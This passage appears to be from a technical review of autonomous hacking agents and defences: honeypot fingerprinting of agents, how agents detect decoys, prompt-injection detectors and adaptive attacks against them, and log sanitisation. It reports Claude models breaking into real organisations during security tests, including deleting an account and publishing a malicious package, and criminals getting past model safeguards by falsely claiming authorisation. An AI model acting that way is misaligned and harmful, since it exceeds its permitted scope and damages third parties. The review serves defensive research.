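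The eight include at least one doubtful case, a visitor who followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands. The method also misses every agent that ignores the injection. The count suggests that autonomous agents were rare among attackers at the time, but it can't show how rare.

Reworr later worked with Dario Pasquini, one of the creators of Mantis, on a way to identify the model and harness behind an attack. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from a biblical story in which the pronunciation of one word reveals where a speaker comes from. Its traps require the agent to supply something revealing to get what it is looking for, rather than relying on it to obey a planted order.

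One trap is a tool server that offers deployment keys for electrical substations. To open a session, a client must state which model it uses. To get the keys, it must write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. These requirements look routine, but they give the defender a sample of the model's writing.

The best requirement is one that different attackers meet in different ways. For a requirement g and two attackers A and A′, Pasquini and colleagues define its discriminative power as

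δ(g) = average of TV(g(A), g(A′)) over all pairs of different attackers

Here g(A) is the distribution of inputs that attacker A provides. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Opening a home page has a value near 0 because almost every agent does it the same way, while a free-text form has a higher value.

Agents often gave a false name, usually that of a retired model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The software therefore skips names on a list of common false answers and accepts the first valid name that remains. This rule identified the model correctly in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for accepting the first name the agent gave. If there is no valid name, the software compares short sequences of letters in the agent's writing with samples from known models.

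The combined method identified the correct model among 15 candidates in 90% to 92% of runs on the two traps that collected writing. It did about as well when the software had no earlier samples from the agent's harness or type of task. With writing alone, the software was right in 36% to 54% of runs, compared with the 7% expected from guessing. Most of the combined method's accuracy therefore came from agents honestly naming their model.

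An attacker can make the agent give a fake name by adding a few sentences to its instructions. In a test with six models, this reduced the combined method's accuracy from 95% to 8%. The software was still right 77% of the time when it used only the writing. Pasquini and colleagues suggest ignoring any name for which the defender has no writing samples, which raised accuracy to 79%. However, all the fake names in the test belonged to models without samples. An attacker could instead choose one of the other 14 candidates, which do have samples, and the software would accept the name unless it also checked whether the writing matched.

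Identifying the harness relies on behaviour that the model doesn't control. One trap shows the agent a log with three credentials, each in a format that some harnesses partly mask before the model sees it. If the agent later tries to log in with a masked credential, the form of the mask reveals the harness. The trap also delays one reply for 150 seconds to measure when the harness times out. With four candidate harnesses, the method identified the correct one in 92% of runs.

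Pasquini and colleagues also compared their approach with prompt injection on the tool server. Agents gave their true model name in 14 of 15 runs when they were required to name a model, but in none of 30 when an injected request asked for it. They still reacted to the injection, sending 27 messages with blank or false names. Injection might therefore reveal that a language model is present, which is all Reworr and Volkov needed in 2024. But it also exposes the decoy. In all 21 runs suitable for this comparison, the agent recognised the text as a prompt injection, and in 12 of them it went on to call the server a honeypot or trap.

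Decoys outside the laboratory are now catching what appear to be autonomous agents. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* describes a visitor to a decoy tool server run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). The visitor used one of the tools to steal fake credentials 348 milliseconds after reading what the tools did, then took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. AWS has moderate confidence that this was an autonomous agent, because a person would have needed much longer to learn the tools and a fixed script couldn't have used tools it had never seen.

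Some defenders go further and run code on the attacker's machine. @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた* reports that the security company NebuSec did this to ARTEX in 33 of 36 tests without prompt injection. This raises the same legal problems as Mantis's active mode.

Defenders can learn a great deal from a decoy without touching the attacker's machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that Symantec set up a fake AI service that looked unprotected. Attackers look for such services to run their agents at someone else's expense. One attacker sent the decoy its agent's complete instructions, which described about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

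## Whether an agent can tell what kind of setting it is in

A decoy occupies an attacking agent only while the agent mistakes it for a real target. That mistake wastes the agent's effort and may expose its operator. An agent can also make the opposite mistake, treating a real system as an exercise or assuming that the owner has agreed to a test, which can lead it to break into a company that never gave permission.

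An agent can investigate whether a server is a decoy much better than it can investigate whether the owner has given permission. Whether the server is a decoy depends partly on its software, which the agent can probe. But permission is an agreement between people, and the server may look exactly the same without it.

### Clues an agent can check

*SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reviews the ways attackers recognise honeypots. Some clues are in the system's contents, such as default user accounts or several databases supposedly running on one small device. Others are in its behaviour, such as replies that arrive too slowly or a process monitor whose figures never change. A honeypot may also lack functions that a real system has, so that a download appears to succeed but no file arrives. Attackers can use machine learning to combine many weak clues.

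A language model can fill a decoy with believable files and replies, but it can't send real network traffic just by describing it. Spammers were already exploiting this limitation of simulated systems in 2004 with a tool called Honeypot Hunter, which requested a connection from a suspected decoy back to the spammer's own machine. If the server reported success but no connection arrived, it was a decoy. The defender couldn't forge the result because the spammer controlled the receiving machine.

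An implausibly easy reward is a weaker clue. The Cowrie honeypot can accept any password, and some agents notice when nonsense usernames work, but real companies have weak passwords too. In the system that Roh and colleagues tested, the decoy is a copy of the real application, so an agent can learn very little from the software's fingerprints.

### Rouxii's test with and without clues

Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, measured how much it helps to tell an agent how to recognize honeypots. Rouxii is a penetration-testing framework in which a model chooses from a fixed set of probes, then labels each service as a honeypot, real or absent. One version gave the model only the raw probe results. The other explained known honeypot fingerprints, pointed out any that appeared in the results and supplied a classification rule.

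Each of three open models, with 27 to 32 billion parameters, worked through eleven network layouts twelve times. The layouts contained three open-source honeypots. Cowrie imitates a server that accepts remote logins over SSH, Conpot imitates an industrial controller, and GasPot imitates the tank gauge at a petrol station. The table combines the results for the three models.

| Service | Honeypot | Recognised without clues | Recognised with clues |
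|---|---|---|---|
| SSH login | Cowrie | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| Web page | Conpot | 82 of 216 (38%) | 215 of 216 (99.5%) |
| Modbus (industrial protocol) | Conpot | 0 of 216 (0%) | 194 of 216 (90%) |
| S7 (industrial protocol) | Conpot | 4 of 216 (2%) | 215 of 216 (99.5%) |
| Tank gauge | GasPot | 5 of 216 (2%) | 214 of 216 (99%) |
| All services | | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |

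The probes found suspicious signs almost equally often in both versions, so Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that framing, rather than a lack of evidence, limited detection. "Framing" understates the difference, because the second prompt told the model what each sign meant and gave it a rule for reaching a verdict. The 97% result shows that a model can match a published description to the product it describes.

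The clues didn't make the agents more likely to mistake the one real service in the test, an SSH server, for a honeypot. They did so in one of 142 verdicts with clues and seven of 142 without. However, the test had no real industrial devices, so an agent that called every industrial service a honeypot would have scored 100% on those services. The paper's counts suggest that 93 of the 1,072 honeypot labels the agents gave with clues were wrong. One was for the real SSH server, and the other 92 were apparently for ports with nothing behind them.

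### Custom decoys

The 97% result probably also applies to the many honeypots that run with default settings. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide study that identified 7,605 honeypots, each from a single packet. Their owners had not updated 27% of them in the previous 31 months.

A decoy built for one company has no published fingerprints, so the 19% is a better guide to how an agent would do against it. It is only a rough guide, since larger models may notice more on their own. The models recognised the SSH honeypot Cowrie fairly often without help, probably because their training data contained far more about SSH than about tank gauges. Research reviewed by Bridges and colleagues found that changing a standard honeypot's banners, files and network settings makes it harder to recognise. The decoys that AgentSnare generates also defeated an agent designed to spot them.

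Agents that recognised a honeypot didn't always leave it alone. In 21% of cases, agents with clues still recommended attacking a target they had just called a honeypot. When Rouxii gave them ways to sabotage a honeypot, they chose sabotage in 655 of 663 decisions. One attack froze Conpot without leaving anything in its log, and its network ports still appeared open. Another changed the station name that GasPot reported to later visitors. A defender who uses a decoy as a sensor should therefore check that it still answers requests properly, since an open port doesn't show that it is working.

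### Choosing hosts under a budget

An attacker doesn't need certainty about each host, only a good way to choose the next one. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, gave each host i a score:

s_i = b_i V_i − (1 − b_i) P − μ c_i

Here b_i is between 0 and 1 and rises as the host looks more genuine, V_i is the severity of the host's known flaw, and P is a penalty for entering a honeypot. The last term lowers the score as the attacker spends money on the host, where c_i is the amount spent so far and μ increases when the attacker is using up its budget too fast.

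Suppose host A has b = 0.8 and V = 0.9, while host B has b = 0.55 and V = 1. With the study's P of 0.438, A's score starts at about 0.63 and B's at about 0.35, so the agent attacks A first even though its flaw is less severe. If μ is 10, spending three cents on A without success lowers A's score to about 0.33, and the agent switches to B.

The test network had eight honeypots and 12 vulnerable machines. The attacking agent used the CAI framework with OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model that could break into at most four of the 12. Xie and colleagues compared their method with choosing hosts at random and with dividing the budget equally. They ran each method three times per budget, so the highest possible total in the table is 12.

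| Budget per run | Scoring method | Equal division | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| $3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| $4 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| $5 | 11 | 9 | 7 |

The scoring method was ahead from $3 upwards, but with three runs each, a lead of two machines could be chance. Much of its success also comes from giving up on expensive hosts. Without the spending term, the total at $5 fell from 11 machines to 1, apparently because the agent kept returning to the same host. Removing the check for honeypots before entry reduced the total only to 10, but raised average spending on honeypots from $0.18 to $0.61 per run.

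That first check examined how each service handled its network protocol. It caught four of the eight honeypots and rejected no real machines. A simpler check of the services' banners caught three and rejected one real machine.

A second check, after the agent had broken in, tested whether commands behaved consistently and whether the host could connect to an outside collector. It correctly classified all 16 hosts it examined, but the researchers had configured the network to block this connection from honeypots and allow it from real machines. Many companies also block outgoing connections from their real servers, and on those networks the check would lead the agent to abandon genuine targets.

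### The cost of suspicion

Suspecting honeypots helps an attacking agent only if most of the hosts it suspects are decoys. Cordeiro and colleagues also tested HackingBuddy, an existing agent that works over SSH, without giving it any clues. It called the Cowrie honeypot a honeypot in 31 of 198 cases and the real server a honeypot in 35 of 198. If it had skipped every host it suspected, it would have avoided the real server slightly more often than the decoy. Defenders can exploit such mistakes by making real systems look fake, as Tracebit did with its false report labelling real targets as canaries.

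Suspicion can also hinder human attackers. The Tularosa study tested 130 professional red-teamers, people hired to test an organisation's security by attacking its systems. Some faced decoys and some didn't, and the researchers told only some of them that deception might be present. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, those who were warned made less progress and put in more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys.

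The result may not carry over from people to models. A person who suspects a trap may worry about exposure or lose confidence, and has limited working hours. An agent's operator can start more copies, and the agent may give little weight to a warning followed by thousands of lines of tool output.

Rouxii provides some evidence that models become more cautious. The researchers asked each agent for its next step, then asked again after stating that honeypots were present. The agents then switched to avoiding 23% of the targets they had planned to attack when there were no clues, and 40% when there were clues. This resembles the human reaction, but the agents were only answering a questionnaire, so the result doesn't show that they would make less progress in an actual attack.

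### False claims of permission

The person who gives the agent its task can also cause the opposite error. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how spies had used Claude to attack other organisations. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group led Claude to believe that it was working for a security firm on defensive testing. The group tried to enter about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently.

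Here the adversary was the operator, who could write the agent's goal as well as its observations. Screening tool output for planted instructions wouldn't have helped, because the false statement came from the operator, whom the agent was supposed to obey.

The method doesn't require much skill. Cisco Talos examined logs of prompts that criminals had left on computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Claiming to own the target was among the most common ways around the models' safeguards, and it often worked without further proof, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. Other criminals described the work as an exercise or as part of a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

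Refusing all such requests would also turn away testers who make the same claims truthfully. In IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of Talos says it is hard to see how a model could support legitimate testers and keep criminals out when both want the same kind of work.

### Real systems mistaken for an exercise

In 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises that were part of Anthropic's security tests. Their instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in July, and the company reported a fourth in September.

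Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company when it found a real one with nearly the same name. It attacked the real company in four runs and deleted a user account in one of them. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, and 15 outside systems installed it. It then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter that company's database. An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target and broke into neighbouring systems, which it took for other competitors' targets. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work, and it later broke into another organisation's machine.

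The models couldn't have identified their setting from realism alone, since good exercises imitate real companies in detail. In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because the models had written that they believed the systems were simulated. By September, it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on these statements. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reading of the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task.

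The main evidence of bias comes from showing individual tool results to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the original model clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the fresh copies had to say whether the results were real, while the original model did not address the question in 27% of its actions. But in the remaining 72%, it described the results as part of the simulation.

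With stronger evidence that its target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility far more often but was about as likely to go ahead. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to publishing the package and added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

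Opus 4.7's error was about permission. When Anthropic paused its run and questioned it, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When asked who had authorised it, it always admitted that it had no authorisation for a real company's system. In replays, adding a record of the company's domain registration reduced the rate of action against the company only from 69% to 67%. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining action was read-only. A direct message from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

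An agent that can't rule out a real target should also weigh the possible harm, as it would before isolating a server. If attacking a real target would do 99 times as much harm as the exercise is worth, the agent should continue only if the chance that the target is real and off limits is below 1%. In one replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less, although it had received no new evidence.

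These results come from Anthropic's study of its own models, in which other language models graded many of the answers. The evaluation organisation METR has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so only after correctly saying that the setting was simulated, so the test can't establish whether they would stop if the systems were real.

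Telling the models truthfully that they had internet access might not have been enough to prevent unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet in a separate test, and the model still took unauthorised actions there.

### Proof from outside the conversation

An agent can sometimes find evidence that it lacks permission, such as a notice prohibiting access or the name of an unrelated company, but it can't establish permission in the same way. A criminal can forge any contract or owner's letter that an honest tester might paste into the conversation. Asking more questions doesn't solve this, because the same person answers them. Even a message on the target machine proves little if an intruder may already control it.

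Someone other than the person requesting the attack therefore has to confirm permission. A testing company could contact the owner using contact details it already has, agree on a list of systems, and have the harness block traffic to everything else. The model wouldn't have to judge whether a target was real or whether a claim was honest. Such a list, correctly enforced, would have stopped all four of Anthropic's incidents.

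Automatic checks take less work but provide weaker evidence. A model's provider could ask a customer to publish a code on the website they want to test. This would show that the customer controls the site, but an intruder who had taken it over could publish the code too. The provider would also need to enforce the restriction on its own servers, because a criminal who runs the harness can remove any list of permitted sites it contains. If an attacker runs an open model on their own computer, no provider is involved to carry out these checks.

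## Screening and sanitising what the agent reads

A list of permitted targets limits the damage an agent can do after something has misled it. Other defences act earlier, on the text the agent reads. A detector is a classifier that flags each observation that seems to contain planted instructions. Resistance training makes the model less likely to obey such instructions. Sanitisation removes text that an outsider could have written, whether or not it looks hostile.

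| Defence | Planted orders | False facts | Spoofed environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Catches familiar wording but misses many disguised orders | Misses most, because they contain no order | Misses them, because each reply looks normal |
| Resistance training | Stops most simple orders, though persistent attackers still get through | Gives little protection, because the agent needs facts from its tools | Gives little protection |
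| Sanitisation | Removes them from every field it covers | Removes those an outsider typed into a covered field | Gives no protection, because the adversary writes the whole record |

On the invented billing server, any of the three might deal with the fake note in the browser field, but none would deal with the false backup entry, which contains no instructions and which the intruder wrote after taking control of the server.

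### Three detectors and a false diagnosis

Pasquini and colleagues tested three detectors on AIOpsDoom, their attack that plants a false cause and a harmful remedy in telemetry: PromptShields, a commercial Microsoft service; Prompt-Guard 2, a small open model from Meta; and DataSentinel, a language model that its developers trained against simulated attackers. Each detector examined everything the agent received, line by line, including log entries and command output.

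PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of the planted texts, and DataSentinel flagged 15%. No detector flagged a harmless line, which Pasquini and colleagues describe as perfect precision. This means very little for PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2, because they flagged nothing at all.

One explanation from Pasquini and colleagues is that an ordinary injection is meant to replace the agent's task, while a false diagnosis fits the task and changes only the evidence. An operations agent is supposed to look for causes and remedies, so text that supplies both looks relevant.

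DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). If the text diverts the model to another task, the model fails to repeat the key and DataSentinel raises an alarm. A claim that an encryption setting caused an outage gives the model no other task, so the model will probably repeat the key and DataSentinel will raise no alarm.

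The other explanation is that developers train detectors mainly on ordinary prose, which looks very different from log entries. Shah's LogJack tests support this, since two commercial filters caught planted texts when given them alone but missed nearly all of them inside logs. Pasquini and colleagues didn't run the detectors on ordinary injections in the same log lines, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each explanation contributes.

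Better training data might solve the problem of format, but a detector would still need a second source of evidence to check whether the web server really lacks support for the site's encryption settings.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Detectors also flag harmless text, and harmless events far outnumber manipulated ones. Suppose a company's agent reads one million events a day, and 20 of them are manipulated. The detector catches 95% of the manipulated events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

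True alarms = 0.95 × 20 = 19

False alarms = 0.001 × 999,980 ≈ 1,000

Share of alarms that are true = 19 / 1,019 ≈ 1.9%

At five minutes per alarm, analysts would need about 85 hours a day to review them all. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 53,000. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate was that low, a tester would have to run it on roughly 160,000 harmless events without a false alarm.

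Real detectors can have false-positive rates well above 0.1%. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested detectors on web pages presented in three ways, and BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rates were 1.35%, 7.40% and 5.77%. At a million events a day, those rates would produce between 13,500 and 74,000 false alarms. The tests used web pages rather than logs, but the spread shows that a rate measured on one format may not hold for another.

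Security data may be especially hard to screen because so much of it resembles an attack. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) similarly found that harmless prompts that looked malicious raised the false-alarm rate of jailbreak detectors, which try to catch users' attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

A thousand false alarms matter less if no person has to read them. The harness could replace each flagged passage with a neutral label, or require approval before the agent takes any containment action in that incident. It should keep the rest of the event, because otherwise an intruder could hide an attack by adding an obvious injection to it.

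### Attackers who test their text first

The 95% detection rate in the example assumes that attackers don't adjust their text to the detector. Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against attackers who do. In some attacks, a program proposed a text, observed how the defence responded and revised the text. The team also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

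The table shows how often the automated search succeeded against the defences for which Nasr and colleagues report its results on prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
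| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect injections with a classifier | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detects injections with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Attacks from a fixed set had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A separate attack that used reinforcement learning bypassed DataSentinel in every case by redefining terms in the original task instead of openly replacing it.

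Many successful injections looked like routine business. One claimed that company policy required deleting a tracking file whenever somebody moved a calendar appointment. The cover stories that fooled Canale's triage models were similar. A detector strict enough to flag the calendar text would also flag many genuine notes.

Nasr and colleagues gave their search the detector's confidence score after each attempt, whereas someone who plants text in a company's logs usually gets no such feedback. But anyone can download Prompt-Guard 2 and practise against it. The rates are therefore closest to the worst case, in which the attacker knows which detector the company uses and can test against the same one.

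Similarly, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks beat each of eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time. Some new tests still use fixed attacks. *PIDS-Bench*, released in September 2026, assumes an attacker who gets no feedback and never adapts, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a defence would stop a persistent attacker.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. The copied FRUITSHELL comment is the kind of text a detector should catch.

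### Models trained to resist

Training against prompt injection has improved since those tests. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks collected in a public red-teaming contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

The Google DeepMind researchers then built a stronger attacker from several teams of agents. These agents write candidate texts, see how the target responds and receive a score. They share notes and can look up the best texts found so far. In each of 100 scenarios, the planted text had to make the target call a tool unrelated to the user's request. For example, it had to make an agent booking a tutoring session record someone's vital signs. An attack counted only if the target called the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

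The swarm found working attacks even against models that had seemed robust on public tests. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash resisted poorly. Every target became easier to attack when the attacker used a more capable model, so a resistance score may go out of date even if the defended model doesn't change.

Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless goals because they wanted to measure only whether a model followed a planted order, and a model that would follow one may still stop when the action is obviously malicious. The success rates may therefore overstate how often an attacker could make a model delete a user's files. The rates may be a better guide for response agents, because isolating a server or resetting an account is an ordinary part of their job. The researchers also tested Gemini without the external protections that Google normally uses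 with it.

### SecureCAI

In *SecureCAI*, Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) applied training against prompt injection to security work. They wrote five principles for a model that analyses logs, emails and malware. For example, the model must never run or rebuild commands it finds in the material, and it must not play down a threat because of suggestions in the material. They then trained the model to prefer answers that follow the principles and to avoid known unsafe answers. The complete system also sanitises its input.

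In the reported results, the average attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 4.3%, while accuracy on harmless tasks rose from 91.5% to 95.1%. For comparison, a filter that removed statistically unusual text reduced accuracy to 75.0% because it also removed genuine evidence.

The evaluation has serious gaps. Ali and colleagues give 51,750 as both the number of training pairs and the number of test attacks, and they don't say how they separated the two. If the model trained on the test attacks, the 4.3% mostly shows that it learned them. They also don't name the base model, so other researchers can't repeat the work or judge whether that model was unusually easy to fool. Their one example of a poisoned log is a direct order to ignore earlier instructions, a kind of attack that never worked on GPT-4o-mini in Pandey and Bhujang's classification test.

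Half of the test attacks, including requests typed directly by a user and triggers meant to activate hidden behaviour from training, didn't involve logs, emails or malware. Ali and colleagues also tested four types of attack that were absent from the training data, and these succeeded 7.9% of the time. This is better evidence, but the four types come from research on jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

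Ali and colleagues list adaptive attacks in their test plan but don't report how often those attacks succeeded, only that an "adherence score" stayed above 0.92 as the attacks became stronger. The score measures how similar an answer is to the written principles, so an answer could score well and still omit the intrusion. SecureCAI may well reduce simple injections, but MetaSecAlign's jump from 2% to 96% is a reason not to rely on the 4.3% figure.

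### The UK position

In a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated, even with detectors, training models to resist it, and markers around outside text. David C advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Buyers should be especially cautious about blocklists of known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

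This prediction is based on how current models work and has not been proved. It also concerns the model more than the system around it. Strict CaMeL, for example, stopped every data injection attack in Choi and colleagues' test, but far fewer tasks were completed. David C recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, and suggests that an LLM may be the wrong choice if the owner can't accept the remaining risk.

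David C passes on the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, a response agent that reads an intruder's log entries would lose the right to isolate the intruder's machine, so some other component would have to make that decision.

### How AIOpsShield cleans a log line

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues built against their own attack, doesn't try to recognise hostile text. It finds out in advance where outsiders can write and hides whatever appears there. The setup has four steps:

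1. A crawler lists the pages, forms and other inputs through which the application accepts data. Engineers can add any that it missed.
2. AIOpsShield sends a canary, in this case a unique string, through every input on the list, including cookies and request headers.
3. It collects the application's logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the canary, allowing for changes in capitals or encoding. A field that contains the canary is tainted, which means that an outsider can control its contents.
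4. For each type of tainted record, a language model writes a template that separates the fixed wording from the changing values and labels each value. Software tests the template on records that contain random characters and returns any errors to the model. If a record already has a strict structure, such as JSON, software derives the template without a model.

Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates before the agent reads it. The table follows a simplified log line from the social network that Pasquini and colleagues attacked.

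| Stage | Log line |
|---|---|
| Setup | Login failure: user CANARY is not registered |
| Attack | Login failure: user (false cause and harmful remedy) is not registered |
| Version the agent reads | Login failure: user User#12 is not registered |

The sanitised log still shows the agent that a login failed and when. Because AIOpsShield always replaces the same value with the same label, 500 failed logins for one name appear as 500 failures for User#12. The original log stays unchanged, so an engineer can look up the real text.

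### Results and missed inputs

The setup produced 12 templates for the hotel booking service, 84 for the social network and 132 for the astronomy shop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated the attacks that had succeeded 90% of the time, and none worked.

The result is less conclusive than it looks. The attack and the defence used the same tools to find inputs, so the attack was unlikely to reach a field that the defence had missed. A real attacker might find an old mobile interface that the crawler never visited. AIOpsShield changes only records that match a template, so text from that interface would reach the agent unchanged.

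Pasquini and colleagues argue that the defender has the advantage because the company can read its own source code and an attacker usually can't. This is true, but the company has to find every input, while the attacker needs only one. New versions of the software can also add inputs and log messages, so the company would need to repeat the setup after updates.

To check the effect on normal work, Pasquini and colleagues gave an agent 12 tasks from AIOpsLab with no attacker present, running each task three times with AIOpsShield and three times without. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. Five tasks were too hard for the agent either way, so they couldn't reveal any harm. On the other seven, the agent succeeded in 18 of 21 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 21 with it.

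All 12 tasks involved either a wrongly configured network port or a missing database user, and neither fault depends on what a customer typed. If an unusual character in a customer's name crashed the application, the label would hide the cause from the agent, and an engineer would have to open the original record.

Hiding outsiders' text also doesn't stop them from influencing the agent through their behaviour, because they can still decide which errors occur and how often. For example, an outsider might get an agent to lock a customer's account by deliberately failing to log in to it hundreds of times.

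### Evidence that a defender can't remove

AIOpsShield relies on three features of telemetry: an application produces a limited set of record types, the records have a regular structure, and finding a fault seldom requires text from outsiders. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the last condition does not hold for many other uses of language models, where the answer depends on untrusted material such as web pages.

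Sanitisation fails completely for malware because it would remove the whole sample and leave the agent with nothing to analyse. A code-review pipeline can remove comments, as Cloudflare recommends, but the remaining names, strings and logic also come from the submitter, and the reviewer has to judge them.

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentPI to expose defences that withhold such material. In its five kinds of task, the agent must use what it observes to decide what to do.

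Security logs fall between telemetry and malware in how easily they can be sanitised. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on agents in security operations centres as well, but their defence would be harder to use there. Replacing the browser field with a label would hide the fake note on the billing server, but it would also hide an SQL injection attempt in that field, which a triage agent needs to see.

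As a compromise, software could run signature rules on the original text and give the agent the results along with the label. The agent would learn that a request matched a rule for SQL injection without reading the request. But it would miss attacks that no rule covers, and finding those is one of the main reasons to use a language model for triage.

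## Detecting manipulation from actions and independent evidence

When planted text or a false record gets past the screening, a defender can still compare the agent's conclusions and actions with evidence the adversary didn't write. The table shows where such comparisons could help when conventional alarms don't go off.

| Outcome | Conventional alarm that might fire | Why it may not help | Other signal |
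|---|---|---|---|
| Missed threat | A signature or traffic alert on the original intrusion | The agent closes the alert, or the intruder uses a valid account and triggers none | An independent record contradicts the verdict, someone touches a decoy, or the agent misses a seeded incident |
| Refusal or stall | A malware detector flags the file the agent declined to analyse | A refusal or timeout breaks no security rule | The case has no verdict, or refusals rise suddenly |
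| Wasted effort | A traffic monitor notices an unusual number of requests | The agent has permission to make them and may spread them out | The agent repeats steps without finding new evidence |
| Harmful action | A traffic monitor notices that a healthy server has gone quiet | The damage is already done, and the log shows a successful containment | No independent evidence supported the action, or it depended on text an outsider could write |

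### Comparing logs, metrics and traces

Logs record single events, metrics count or measure activity, and traces follow a request from one service to the next. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* proposes checking whether the three agree. Let φ_m, φ_t and φ_l be comparable facts that software extracts from the metrics, traces and logs, and let d measure how far they disagree. The evidence passes only if

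d(φ_m, φ_t, φ_l) ≤ δ

The operator chooses the threshold δ from clean data before testing any attacks. If d exceeds δ, the agent must either find more confirmation or lose some of its authority to act. The survey proposes this but reports no experiment on it.

Suppose the intruder on the billing server copies customer records, then edits the log to show 2,000 database reads in an hour, which is a normal number. The metrics show 40,000 reads and the traces show 39,000. A simple choice for d is the gap between the highest and lowest figures, divided by the highest:

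d = (40,000 − 2,000) / 40,000 = 0.95

If d stays below 0.10 in clean hours, the operator could set δ to 0.10, and the forged log would fail the test.

But if all three figures come from software on the billing server, the intruder can change them all to 2,000. Then d is zero, and the forged figures agree more closely than the true metrics and traces did.

The test can also accept a false explanation for a correct number. The forged backup entry leaves the 40,000 reads in place but attributes them to the nightly backup. AIOpsDoom would probably pass for the same reason, although the survey cites it as an example of the threat. Its failed requests were real, so the logs and metrics match, and only the stated cause is false. To catch such an explanation, a defender has to compare it with a record kept elsewhere, such as the backup service's list of jobs.

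### HunterAgent with deleted and forged records

Intruders delete records as well as forge them. In *HunterAgent*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both tactics on a system that reconstructs an intrusion step by step after an alert. A language model suggests steps that may be missing from the record, and ordinary software then searches the surviving telemetry for a match. If the model suggests a network connection, for example, the software looks for one with the same addresses, ports and protocol at about the same time.

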